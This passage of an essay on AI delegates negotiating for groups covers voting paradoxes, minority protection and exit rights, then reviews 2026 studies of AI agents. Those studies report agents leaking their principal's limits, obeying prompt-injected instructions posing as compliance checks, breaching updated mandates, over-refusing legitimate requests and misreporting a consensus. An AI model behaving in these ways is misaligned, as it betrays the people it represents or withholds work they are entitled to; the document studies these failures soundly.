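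For large groups, Tessler and colleagues propose working in stages. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table, then combine the statements ten at a time. Members could inspect the text at each stage, which makes invented opinions easier to catch. But the views of scattered minorities could be lost. If the nature community's 100 members were spread evenly across ten tables, each table would have two or three of the 25 strict members. If each table's statement played down their view, little of it would reach the later stages. The slate algorithm avoids this because it looks for like-minded people across the whole group.

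They also propose showing people the model's prediction of how they would rank each statement, so that they can correct it. This matters most for members whose rankings the model predicts badly, such as people who write in non-standard English. Without their corrections, the simulated election could count everyone's vote equally and still get some people's votes wrong more often than others'.

The strongest safeguard, suggested by Fish and colleagues, is to have participants vote on the model's slate alongside statements they have written themselves. They would adopt the slate only if none of their own statements gave a large enough group of them a justified complaint. In the nature community, the 25 strict members could then block a slate that left them out, even if the model had been wrong about all of them. The vote would also protect against someone who hid instructions to the model in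 their answers.

Writing a mandate that members accept as theirs depends on the members reading and voting. On Habermolt, only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion revised one. Some of the other 83 may have been happy with their agent's opinion, but others probably never looked at it. So a delegate shouldn't treat silence as approval of its mandate.

The delegate should also test the draft on specific deals before anyone approves it. It could ask each member, "Under this text I would give up the north valley to prevent 3 units of suffering for each unit of land. Is that what you meant?" If a member supports the text but rejects the deal, the text is too vague and needs another draft. After enough drafts, members would at least agree on what the mandate says, but the 25 would still oppose what the delegate was going to do.

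## How should the delegate treat members who disagree?

The 25 members need 10 units of suffering prevented for each unit of wilderness, so they lose if the delegate accepts an offer of 3, even if the mandate describes them well. The simplest approach is to overrule them by majority vote. But the delegate also has to explain its decisions to the other side, and decisions made by majority vote don't always have a coherent explanation.

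### Majorities that contradict themselves

Suppose the three members of a community agree that they should accept a deal only if the counterparty will keep its word and the price is high enough.

| Member | Will the counterparty keep its word? | Is the price high enough? | Accept the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cal | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

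Each member is consistent, but most members think the first condition holds, most think the second holds, and most reject the deal. Legal scholars had described this problem as the doctrinal paradox before the philosopher Philip Pettit named it the discursive dilemma.

It can happen in the nature community too. Of its 100 members, 75 think an offer of 3 is high enough. Suppose 60 members trust the counterparty, including all 25 who think the offer is too low. Only 35 members then trust the counterparty and think the offer is high enough, so the deal loses 65 to 35 even though each view has a clear majority.

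Changing the size of the majority wouldn't solve the problem in general. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), List and Pettit discuss their proof that no procedure can always give consistent answers to linked questions while meeting four modest conditions. These are that the procedure must allow any combination of consistent individual views, count members equally, use the same rule for every question and leave no question undecided.

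The problem also isn't rare. *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List, 2006) reports that, with two reasons and a large group, a vote on the reasons conflicts with a vote on the conclusion in about 25% of all possible combinations of views. Voting cycles among three options occur in about 9% of combinations.

### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

The three members refuse the deal if they vote only on whether to accept it and keep their reasons private, but they accept it if they vote on the two reasons and let those votes determine the answer.

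If members vote on the conclusion, the delegate must reject the deal without a coherent explanation. If the counterparty asks whether it should pay more or put money in escrow, the majority view on each is that it is unnecessary. Voting on the reasons produces an explanation that the delegate can also apply to the next offer, but it commits the group to a deal that two of its three members oppose. It also encourages members to misstate their views. Ben, for example, could block the deal by pretending to distrust the counterparty.

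In an example from List, three legislators all want to protect a habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons. A majority rejects each reason, so a vote on reasons would leave the habitat unprotected. Value communities probably contain many agreements like this, and they have little to gain from forcing members to agree on their reasons.

For factual questions, voting on the reasons for a decision can be more accurate than voting on the decision itself. Suppose a deal is worth accepting only if two independent claims are both true, and each member has a 65% chance of being right about each claim. If both are true, a member has only a 42% chance of recognising both. List shows that a large group voting directly on the deal would then almost certainly reject it, whereas a group voting on each claim separately would almost certainly make the right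 decision.

The advantage reverses when people can tell that something is wrong but not what. List imagines a space agency's board where most members sense that a shuttle is unsafe but suspect different components. If they vote on one component at a time, they will approve every component. Members who distrust a complicated contract may be in the same position.

A sensible compromise is to vote on the reasons when they are separate facts that members can judge, and on the conclusion when members disagree about values. When the delegate refuses an offer, it can tell the counterparty that some members doubt the counterparty's promises and others want a higher price, instead of inventing a single reason for the group. With three members, giving both reasons is more useful because escrow could win over Cal and a higher price could win over Ben, and either would create a majority.

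### Four ways to treat the 25

Now suppose that everyone in the nature community trusts the counterparty, which makes its offer of 3 on four tracts of one unit each. The table shows each member's total gain or loss in units of suffering prevented, assuming that preventing a unit of suffering is worth the same to everyone.

| Treatment of the 25 | Each of the 40 | Each of the 35 | Each of the 25 |
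|---|---|---|---|
| Overrule them on all four tracts | +8 | +4 | −28 |
| Give them their way on one tract in four | +6 | +3 | −21 |
| Trade all four and pass every gain to them | 0 | 0 | −9.6 |
| Let them leave with a quarter of the land | +6 | +3 | −21 |

Overruling a minority is easiest to defend when different people lose each time, but here the same 25 members always lose. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) points out that a fixed group of 51% can win 100% of the decisions this way, and studies rules under which a group's share of the decisions reflects its size.

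One of these rules is the method of equal shares, which gives each member an imaginary budget to spend on decisions. For the four tracts, it works like this:

1. Each member starts with a budget of 1. The total is 100, so each of the four decisions costs 25.
2. For the first tract, trading would cost each of its 75 supporters one-third of a unit. Keeping the land wild would cost each of its 25 supporters a whole unit.
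3. The method picks the option that costs its supporters less each, so the community trades the tract and the 75 pay.
4. The same thing happens with the second and third tracts, after which the 75 have nothing left.
5. On the fourth tract, the 25 spend their whole budgets and keep it wild.

Chandak and colleagues prove that if a group agrees on every decision, at least one member will get their way on a proportional share of the decisions, rounded down. The 25 all want the same thing, so each gets one tract in four.

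But the 25 get whichever tract comes last. Someone who controlled the order could put an ancient forest first and a gravel pit last. The community could prevent this by considering all four tracts together and letting the 25 choose which one to save.

The method also works only if the delegate knows the number of decisions in advance, which it often won't. A rule called Sequential Phragmén avoids this by keeping a running total of what members have already won and favouring those who have won least. It would also give the 25 one tract in four.

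Groups that agree only some of the time have less protection under equal shares. In one of Chandak and colleagues' examples, 100 people make ten decisions. Seventy of them always agree with each other. The other 30 agree among themselves on the first seven decisions, then all want different things. The 70 win the first seven decisions and use up their budgets. None of the 30 has enough budget to buy a decision alone, so the method stops, and most ways of filling in the last three decisions give those to the 70 too. Sequential Phragmén would have guaranteed the 30 at least two decisions if all 100 had used it from the start.

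Some decisions are linked in ways that make a fair share impossible. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro, 2024) gives an example with two voters and two issues, where accepting one issue means rejecting the other. If two voters disagree about whether to save a valley or a canyon, and only one can be saved, one voter gets their way on both issues and the other on neither. The paper therefore counts a group's complaint only if there is a feasible change that all its members want. Even then, for some sets of linked decisions, every possible outcome leaves some group with a justified complaint. The paper also adapts equal shares so that prices can vary, and a decision that settles several others can have a higher price.

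### Paying the 25 for their loss

Taking turns limits how much the 25 lose but doesn't make up for the loss. The 75 could try to compensate them. At an offer of 3, the 75 gain a total of 115 units on each tract and the 25 lose a total of 175, so full compensation is impossible. At an offer of 4, the 75 would gain 190 and the 25 would lose 150, so the 75 could compensate them fully and still come out ahead.

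It is hard to find something the 75 can use to compensate the 25. Prevented suffering won't work, because it already counts as a benefit to everyone. Restoring 0.7 units of wilderness elsewhere for each unit lost would satisfy the 25, but only by giving them the 10-to-1 rate they originally asked for, since the community would give up a net 0.3 units of wilderness to prevent 3 units of suffering. The compensation has to be something else, such as restored rivers or money for projects that the 25 choose.

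Putting the gains and losses in dollars also tests the assumption behind the table. If preventing a unit of suffering is worth $10 to every member, the 75 would pay up to $1,150 per tract, which is too little to compensate the 25, who would need $1,750. If instead a unit of wilderness is worth $10 to every member, the 75 would pay up to $975 and the 25 would need $175, so compensation is easy. The delegate could therefore ask members for dollar amounts, but this would give richer members more influence and give the 25 a reason to exaggerate.

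Some of the 25 may treat wilderness as sacred and refuse any payment. *Omission and Compromise*, a paper on political groups in Italy, notes that people especially resist exchanging sacred values for things that can be bought. *What Sustains Wars* (2025) warns that material incentives can backfire with committed extremists. These members are very different from armed militants, but they would probably still accept an offer to protect another forest more readily than money.

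### Leaving with a share

The 25 could instead leave with a quarter of the community's land, or of whatever else gives it bargaining weight, and send their own delegate. If they keep their quarter wild, they still lose 21 units each, because they care about the other three tracts too. But they could trade their own tract if somebody offered more than 10.

If the 25 left, they would also lower the community's median exchange rate from 2 among all 100 members to 1 among the remaining 75. The 35 would then belong to a community willing to sell for half of what they need, so they have a reason to keep the 25 in, even though the two groups disagree about this deal.

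A split of about this size happened in the United Methodist Church. In 2019 its governing body temporarily let US congregations leave with their property over disagreements about homosexuality. According to the church's *Part 5*, an official guide to its rule changes, more than 7,600 congregations left, taking about 24% of the members. Christianity Today's *United Methodists Down 7,659 Churches As Exit Window Ends* (2023) reported that this probably cleared the way for more progressive policies, since most of those who left were conservatives. In 2024 the governing body deleted the exit rule by 519 votes to 203, so members can still leave but can't take the building with them.

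A right to leave with assets can also attract people who care only about the assets. Nouns is an online organisation whose members own digital artworks and vote on how to spend a shared treasury. *Introducing Nouns Fork* (Nouns, 2023) described a new way to protect minorities, in which the owners of 20% of the artworks could together leave with a proportional share of the treasury and start a new organisation. The threshold was meant to keep splits rare and prevent financial abuse.

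The Nouns DAO fork didn't work as its designers hoped. Blockworks' *Nouns DAO fork loses half its treasury in 3 days* reports that holders of more than half the artworks left in the first split, taking over $27 million with them. Most of them showed little interest in running the new organisation. Its rules let any member cash out alone, and each artwork was worth about 35.5 ether, a cryptocurrency. Traders had been able to buy one for under 30 ether in mid-August. CoinDesk's *NounsDAO Barrels Toward Treasury Split After NFT Holders Rally for ‘Rage Quit’* (2023) identified some of those leaving as well-known traders who look for such gaps between price and cash-out value.

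A value community could reduce this risk by letting dissenters leave with land or votes but not cash, and by allowing this only for members who joined before the dispute began. A 20% threshold for leaving would let the 25 leave together, but it would prevent a group of 15 from doing so.

### What the threat to leave is worth

Dissenters may never need to use their right to leave. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is failing its members: leaving (exit) and staying to try to change it (voice). *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) shows how the two interact. The model concerns leaders and members but works equally well for a majority and a minority.

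Suppose the two groups have 1 unit of benefit to divide if they stay together. If they split, the 25 get 0.2 and the 75 get 0.4, so 0.4 is lost. If the 25 are disorganised, the 75 can offer them 0.2, just enough to keep them. If the 25 organise and bargain as a group, the Nash solution gives them that 0.2 plus half of the 0.4 that a split would lose, for a total of 0.4.

Now suppose a rival community opens and raises the value of leaving to 0.4 for the 25. They will get 0.4 if disorganised and 0.5 if organised. They are better off either way, but the benefit of organising has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1. If the effort of organising lowers their payoff by 0.15, organising used to be worthwhile and no longer is. Easy exit therefore strengthens an organised minority, but it can stop a minority from organising.

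Loyalty has mixed effects too. If it makes leaving painful, the 75 can offer the 25 less, and in a value community the members who care most about the cause may find leaving hardest. But loyalty can help the 25 if it makes them more willing to speak up.

In Gehlbach's model nobody leaves, because everyone knows exactly what it would take to keep them. The Methodists show how unrealistic this is. *Taking Voice Seriously* raises a deeper objection, that recent models of exit and voice treat exit as the ultimate source of all influence. The 25 might also win by persuading others. If they took some of the 35 to see the tracts, they might change a few votes without threatening to leave.

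An option could also matter even if nobody will take it up. In *Bargaining cum Voice* (Gersbach and Haller, 2010), members argue for better treatment in their current group by pointing to the best group they could imagine forming. Gersbach and Haller assume that such arguments work and don't explain why, but a detailed plan for a new community would plausibly get more attention than a complaint.

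The delegate affects all this because it knows how many members share an objection. If it told the 25 how many of them there were and helped them write a joint demand, they could organise with almost no effort. A delegate that shared this information only with the majority would be taking sides.

### What to tell the counterparty

The counterparty could use the same information to split the community. Harvard's Program on Negotiation advises negotiators to look for differences within the other team. In its example, a developer learns that some members of a neighbourhood committee are worried about green space and others about traffic, and offers to add a community garden.

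A group whose members bargain separately can do badly even when they all want the same thing. *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement* (Che and Spier, 2007) models a defendant who makes separate take-it-or-leave-it offers to several plaintiffs. The plaintiffs settle for less than their claims are jointly worth, and the problem gets worse with more plaintiffs.

Suppose each member of the nature community owns one parcel and the counterparty learns everyone's exchange rate. It could trade for the parcels of the 40 at 1.1 units of prevented suffering each, and for those of the 35 at 2.1. It would then get 75 parcels by preventing 117.5 units of suffering, instead of the 225 required at its original offer of 3. The 75 would miss out on almost half of the suffering reduction they could have won, while the 25 would see the same amount of wilderness lost as under the original offer.

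Even if the counterparty must deal with the whole community, the effect of disclosure depends on whose agreement it needs. If a simple majority is enough, it can ignore the 25 and cut its offer to just above 2. If every member must agree, it will learn that no offer below 10 can succeed. *Bargaining with Non-Monolithic Players* (Pereau, Caparrós and Tazdaït, 2005) reports a related result for coalitions that know their own strength when the other side doesn't. If the coalition might split, it loses this informational advantage, and the other side looks at how many of the coalition's members are weak or strong.

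So the delegate should normally keep members' names, their rates and the number of members at each rate private. It could give this information to a neutral mediator, which might find a package that suits the 25 without revealing what they would accept.

But the delegate must disclose dissent when the counterparty would otherwise rely on a promise the community can't keep. If the 25 intend to keep protesting against a dam, for example, the delegate has to say so, even though this will probably lower the price. It also shouldn't claim members are united when they aren't. It can say "a substantial minority opposes this deal" without saying what would change their minds.

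If the 25 want the counterparty to hear their objection, the delegate should pass it on. The 25 could publish it themselves, so the delegate should expect the counterparty to find out about the disagreement and should concentrate on keeping the rates private.

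## How well do current AI agents represent the people they act for?

A delegate that handles dissent well has to keep members' rates private, stay within its mandate and describe the community accurately to the other side. In 2026 several research groups tested AI agents on tasks like these, though the agent usually acted for one person.

### Deals that break the mandate

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test based on five duties that human agents owe their principals under US agency law. The agent must never accept terms worse than the principal's limit (loyalty), must ask before exceeding its authority (obedience) and must keep the principal's secrets (confidentiality). It must also report honestly (candour) and pursue other remedies when the counterparty stonewalls (diligence).

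The test has 252 everyday situations, such as disputing a hospital bill or seeking a refund. Each has seven versions, in which the counterparty uses different tactics. The mandate contains two numbers, like the range of exchange rates suggested for the nature community. The lower number is the principal's limit, and the agent must ask the principal about any offer between the two. In 30% of situations, the principal tightens the limit partway through.

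The principal and counterparty follow fixed rules, and a program checks the record for breaches, so Liu didn't need an AI judge. Each secret includes a distinctive detail, such as a passport number, so the program can tell whether the secret reached the counterparty. To succeed, an agent must get the right outcome, which is sometimes no deal, without breaching loyalty, obedience or confidentiality.

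Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their success rates ranged from 6% to 75%. A simple program that Liu wrote with some inside knowledge of the test succeeded 92% of the time, so the tasks were feasible. The models reached 13,755 agreements, 48% of which involved at least one breach. Even the best model committed a breach in 18% of its agreements. A completed deal is therefore weak evidence that an agent represented its principal faithfully.

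Models were better at respecting the principal's limit than at hiding it. One model told the counterparty that its client would settle for $165 but needed at least $145, and it got $145. When Liu's own program added one sentence revealing the limit, its average gain fell from 70% of the achievable maximum to zero. This is a worst case because the scripted counterparty exploits every disclosure, while today's AI counterparties often don't.

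The counterparty could also attack the agent by disguising instructions in its messages as an automated compliance check. Agents obeyed these instructions in 5% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. When the principal had tightened the limit, 13% of later agreements met the old limit but not the new one. This is a serious fault in an agent that represents a community, because members might vote to change its mandate during talks.

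For one model, Liu added code that blocked unauthorised commitments. This removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements but didn't stop leaks, because the code didn't check the messages. A community could also withhold its rates from the negotiating model and have it pass each offer to a separate program that returns "accept", "refuse" or "ask the members". The model then couldn't reveal the community's rates, though a counterparty could still learn something about them by making many offers.

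Liu didn't test the strongest commercial models and ran the tested models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so better agents may well score above 75%.

### Agents that refuse their own side

An agent can also become useless by overprotecting its principal's information. Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 commercial and open-weight models in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, using a set of 75 tasks called PrincipalBench. The agent talks to its principal in one channel and, in another, to a counterparty who probes for secrets and applies pressure. The main comparison used 36 of the tasks, and AI judges helped decide whether the agent had failed.

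Nine models failed in less than 20% of trials, while three failed in more than half. These three failed mostly by refusing legitimate requests, such as when a principal asked for a summary of her own notes, and rarely leaked anything. On tasks that Li and Shi wrote later, OpenAI's GPT-5 failed 93% of the time.

This fault would be especially awkward in a group delegate, because the information it must hide from the counterparty is often what members need to organise. If the 25 asked how many others shared their objection, an over-cautious delegate might refuse to tell them.

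Li and Shi tried to improve loyalty with a detailed prompt and by training smaller models, but fewer leaks always came with more refusals. When Liu tried their prompt on one model, breaches fell, but so did the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, from 59% to 26%. Li and Shi suspect that this trade-off is a structural limit. *Loyal Agents* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, reporting training that cut leaks by 31 to 44 percentage points and also made agents up to 11 points more useful. However, it measured the drop in leaks in single exchanges, while Li and Shi's counterparties keep up the pressure over several turns.

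### One agent with several users

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a group delegate's position by giving one agent several users with different aims and secrets. It tests 26 models on three kinds of task.

In the first, users gave conflicting instructions and the agent had to follow the more senior person, such as a chief executive over an engineer. These conflicts made nearly all the models worse at following instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%, and the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol's fell from 94% to 87%.

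In the second, the agent had to guard information, such as salaries, that only some users were allowed to see. Protection weakened as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 out of 100 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping authorised users, so over-refusal was a problem here too.

The third task was to schedule a meeting that fitted everyone's availability. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 85% of the time when people shared their full availability and 75% when they shared only part of it. The task was also harder with larger groups. One older model announced a consensus even though a participant had said they couldn't come.

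Scheduling is the closest of the three to what a value community needs, because everyone counts equally. But a meeting time either suits someone or it doesn't, and nobody has to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Yang and colleagues note that they tested whether agents follow explicit rules and left the general problem of combining preferences to future work. Their results suggest that even a community with a perfect aggregation rule would need to check that its delegate was applying it.

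### Agreements that agents forget

Two delegates must also understand each other well enough to make a deal and keep it. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents share a limited supply of resources such as wood and stone. Each agent had private projects that needed different mixtures of these resources. Each could send up to five messages before the two separately submitted their purchases. If their combined requests exceeded the supply, neither got anything. Yao and colleagues ran 720 games of four rounds each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, using only scenarios that each model could solve alone with full information.

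In rounds where the agents' goals conflicted most, exchanging messages raised their joint reward from 18% to 63% of the maximum. But they still asked for too much in 25% of those rounds, and in 16% of rounds overall.

Yao and colleagues identify four causes:

- Agents that had no history with their partner usually did worse.
- Agents stuck to early proposals even when better ones were available.
- Agents split resources equally without finding out who needed what.
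- Agents lost track of what they had agreed.

The fourth is the most worrying for a delegate. An AI judge found a broken agreement in 42% of the rounds where agents asked for too much, though its labels matched human ones only moderately well. Sometimes an agent proposed a split, got it accepted, and then made a new plan that ignored the conversation.

Yao and colleagues revealed both sides' projects at the start for one pair of models. Equal splits that reduced the pair's reward fell from 5% of rounds to under 2%, but agents abandoned agreements almost as often as before (14% of rounds instead of 15%). They also became twice as likely to repeat a poor plan. So a neutral mediator who knows both sides' interests might prevent some bad deals without making the delegates keep to good ones. To hold delegates to their agreements, the parties could write the terms in a shared document and have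 ordinary software check each action against it.

### Advisor, coach or delegate

The agent negotiates alone in all these tests. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied how much control people prefer to keep and how this affects their gains. They put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different players. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as 7 red chips for 3 green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one of them, picked at random, made the trade.

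Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of AI help available in each:

- The advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept or change.
- The coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- The delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't change or veto it.

All three ran on the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could ignore the AI on any turn. In simulations, groups made up entirely of these agents got 59.5% of the largest possible gain, compared with 53.7% for groups of people in an earlier experiment.

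| AI help available | Share of players who preferred it | How often players used it to make offers | Change in the group's gains, in percentage points of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | 55% | +0.6 |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | +2.6 |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | +8.4 |

The other 21% of players wanted no AI. The last column compares each game with the earlier groups that had no AI. If delegates made no difference, a gap as large as the one seen with them would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Correcting for the three comparisons raises this to 10%, above the usual cut-off of 5%, so the evidence that delegates helped is only suggestive.

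People who chose the advisor often mentioned control, and one liked it because "I still have full control". Zhu and colleagues connect this to earlier research showing that people more readily accept an algorithm's help when they can change its output. The players also had no particular reason to trust the delegate, since nobody had told them how good it was.

Zhu and colleagues propose a "human filter" to explain the gains. Offers that began with the AI created more total value than offers people made alone, but players often ignored or weakened the AI's suggestions. They changed 29% of the advisor's proposed offers, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. Only 31% revised their offer after hearing from the coach. The delegate's offers reached the other players unchanged.

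This explanation is only partly convincing. Accepted trades that began with AI were about as common in advisor games as in delegate games, and created nearly as much value (3.20 on average, against 3.29). The trades that people proposed by themselves differed more in value, at 2.68 in advisor games and 3.11 in delegate games. Perhaps the delegate's offers encouraged everyone to make better ones. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger players may have chosen to act alone in delegate games, where using the AI meant giving up control. Players also had only 60 seconds for each proposal, and the AI used about 10 of them, which left less time to consider its advice.

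The result is also difficult to apply to a value community because the experimenters decided what each chip was worth, so an edit that reduced a player's total was a mistake by definition. A member who cuts back a proposed land deal may instead be correcting the delegate's understanding of their values. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the AI acts unless the user vetoes its move within a set time. That seems reasonable for tactics but too weak for giving up a forest, since members may miss the deadline.

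### Predicting what a member would answer

A delegate that can't ask members about every offer has to predict their answers. Researchers study this kind of prediction with digital twins, models that use a person's interviews or past answers to answer new questions as that person.

Some results look impressive. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a study that built digital twins of more than 1,000 people from interviews and reached a relative accuracy of 85% on a US social survey. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins of 2,058 Americans, built from long questionnaires, had a raw accuracy of about 72% and a relative accuracy of 88%, which implies that the people repeated only about 82% of their answers.

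But a twin can score well by giving the most popular answer. If a delegate predicted that all 100 members would accept the offer of 3, it would be 75% accurate but wrong about all 25 who would reject it. Correlation is a better test here because it measures whether people who give higher answers have twins that do too. *synthetic respondents*, a researcher's online notes, reports that Peng and colleagues (2025) found an average correlation of only 0.20 (1 would be perfect) across 164 outcomes in 19 studies.

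Errors can also differ between social groups. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave 14 models eight of a person's survey answers, with or without a demographic profile, and had them predict that person's answers to other questions. The surveys covered 2,513 people in the US.

When the eleven open-weight models had only people's past answers, their estimates of overall opinion were off by 22 to 51 percentage points, so at least 22% of each model's predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution. A simple statistical model was off by about 2 points, but it had learned from other people's real answers to the same question, which a delegate facing a new offer wouldn't have.

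Adding people's profiles helped the models distinguish between social groups, but on one of the surveys they still missed 55% of the real differences. When they found a difference, they got its direction wrong about one time in nine. The errors were worst for religion and ethnic origin. For example, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models had atheists as the more likely group.

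The models typically reproduced 76% of the group differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes. When Wang and colleagues gave models a different person's profile, the predicted group differences mostly followed the profile instead of the person. A delegate with this fault might rely on assumptions about what a Catholic conservationist wanted instead of using what she had told it.

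The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran a similar experiment. Its digital twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults (Smith 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). They also tended to exaggerate differences between groups (Smith 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*), whereas Wang and colleagues' models mostly understated them. A community therefore needs to know which way its own model errs before applying a standard correction.

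*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found no large differences in performance between demographic groups, though accuracy for individuals was limited. But a model that is equally accurate for two groups can still misjudge how they differ. For example, it could be wrong equally often about Catholics and atheists, but in opposite directions.

### Why some errors don't cancel

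When an agent represents a group, its mistakes about individual members average out only if they are independent and aren't biased in one direction.

Suppose a delegate predicts each member's exchange rate, and each prediction is typically off by 1 unit, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the average is the individual error divided by the square root of the number of members, or 0.1 with 100 members. The true mean is 3.6, so the delegate's estimate would be close to that, and it would refuse an offer of 3, as the mean rule requires.

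Now suppose that one model makes all the predictions and sets every rate 0.7 too low. Each prediction is more accurate than before, but the estimated mean is 2.9, so the delegate wrongly accepts the offer. A million members with the same average rate wouldn't help. If b is the size of the shared bias, s the typical size of the independent errors and n the number of members, the typical error in the average is √(b² + s²/n), which approaches b as n grows.

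The errors Wang and colleagues found must be mostly shared, since independent errors across a thousand or more people would have averaged out to a few points. The shift Fulay and colleagues saw towards the models' default view also looks like a shared error.

Shared bias can also make people look too similar. In Wang and colleagues' results, the typical difference between groups was about a fifth of its real size. Suppose a model did the same to the nature community, pulling everyone's rate towards the median of 2. The 40 would appear to need 1.8 instead of 1, the 35 would still need 2, and the 25 would appear to need 3.6 instead of 10. The median would stay the same, so a delegate that checked only that would miss the error. But the mean would fall from 3.6 to 2.3, and an offer of 4 would seem to satisfy all 100 members.

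Asking some real people is a better safeguard than using several models. Several models would help if their biases differed, but the seven that reversed Catholics and atheists shared the same bias. Wang and colleagues point to methods that correct a model's predictions with a small set of human answers. The delegate could ask 20 members chosen at random and compare their answers with its predictions. About five would come from the 25, and their answers would show that the offer of 4 didn't please everyone.

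### What nobody has tested

In most of these experiments, each agent has one principal, the preferences are invented and the stakes are low. Liu's principals are computer programs with refunds to claim. Yang and colleagues include several principals, but fixed rules decide whose wishes prevail. Zhu and colleagues' participants were real people, but the experimenters chose their preferences, and the average bonus was $4.50. The digital twin studies predict real opinions, but the twins did not have to defend them in a negotiation. Anthropic's employees did trade their own belongings, but each had a separate agent, and a bad trade, such as one for an unwanted snowboard, did little harm.

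No experiment here tests an agent that interviews people with real disagreements, combines their views and bargains over something they would hate to lose. A conservation group could run a modest version of this experiment. Its members would privately record which of 20 possible land deals they would accept. A delegate would then interview them and negotiate with another group's delegate, and the researchers would compare the result with the members' recorded answers. Each member would also read how the delegate had described them to the other side. The researchers would need to report the minority's results separately, because a delegate that ignored the 25 members in the minority could still satisfy three-quarters of the group.

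## Should each person have an agent, or the group have one?

Nearly all the agents in those experiments acted for one person. The nature community could work that way too, with each of its 100 members sending their own agent to the talks instead of sharing one. In some negotiations, people who want the same thing get less by bargaining as a group than they would by bargaining separately.

### Three people and 90 units

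Three people have 90 units to split, and nobody gets anything unless all three agree. The Nash solution gives each of them 30. If two of them merge into a single bargainer and share what it wins equally, only two bargainers remain, so each bargainer gets 45. The people who merged end up with 22.5 each, while the third person gains 15.

A group can get less by bargaining as one than its members would get by bargaining separately. Harsanyi pointed this out in 1977, and economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga's *Bargaining and membership* gives a formula for deals that need everyone's consent, in which the blocs at the table split the total equally and each bloc divides its share equally among its members. Big groups therefore lose the most by merging. If the community's 100 members and one company must all agree, the members get about 99% of the gains between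 them if they bargain separately, but half if they merge.

The loss disappears if the merged bargainer has double weight. The Nash solution then maximises x² × (90 − x), where x is the pair's total, which gives the pair 60, or 30 each. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, describe a family of rules in which a group's bargaining weight is proportional to its size raised to a fixed exponent. An exponent of 0 gives all groups equal weight, and an exponent of 1 makes weight proportional to size. An exponent of one-half would give the pair about 52.7 units, or 26.4 each, which is still less than they would get by bargaining separately.

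### The right to talk

The usual explanation of the paradox is that merging replaces several "rights to talk" with one, which helps everybody outside the group. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, makes this precise by treating the right to talk as the right to make a proposal. In his model, bargaining works roughly like this:

1. Each bloc picks a member at random to draft a proposal, which the bloc's other members must accept.
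2. A random draw selects one bloc's proposal, and the other blocs vote on it.
3. If anyone refuses, there is some chance that the proposing bloc drops out with only what its members could get alone. Otherwise the process starts again.

In an earlier version, each bloc was equally likely to be drawn as proposer, so a pair facing one person proposed half the time. Vidal-Puga instead makes the chance proportional to the bloc's size, so the pair proposes two-thirds of the time.

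He tries both rules on an example from other economists. Two people can each produce 1 alone, a third can produce about 2.69 alone, and all three together can produce about 5.19. The first two each have private information that the other can't rely on, so as a pair they produce only 2. The table shows what each of these two can expect, and what would happen if they could trust each other and produce 2.5 as a pair.

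| What the pair can produce | Each bargains separately | They merge, and blocs have equal chances to propose | They merge, and chances depend on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.135 | 1.125 | 1.167 |
| 2.5 | 1.219 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

When the pair can produce 2, a deal with the third person creates an extra 0.5. If the pair and the third person are equally likely to propose, the pair gets half of this and loses slightly by merging. If the chance of proposing depends on size, the pair gets two-thirds and gains by merging. When the pair can produce 2.5, the third person adds nothing, so the proposal rule doesn't matter and the pair gains by merging. The paradox is less of a risk for a community that could achieve a lot together if talks failed, such as by suing or buying land.

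In the published version of the paper, Vidal-Puga (2012) shows that weighting by size removes the paradox whenever a person adds at least as much to a large group as to a small one. Awkwardly, it can also let someone gain by teaming up with a person who contributes nothing. Suppose two people are splitting 1 unit, half each, and one of them teams up with such a newcomer. The new pair gets two-thirds of the unit, with seven-twelfths going to the original partner and one-twelfth to the newcomer.

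Vidal-Puga defends this result with the case of a negotiator who must check with a spouse, so that the other side has to persuade two people. This defense seems fair for a couple who really decide together, but it is less convincing for a community that could recruit 10,000 people who will never read a proposal, even if they are all real.

### When everyone wants the same outcome

These bargainers each want units for themselves, whereas members of a value community all want the same forest to stay wild. If it does, they all get what they want, so the calculation has to change.

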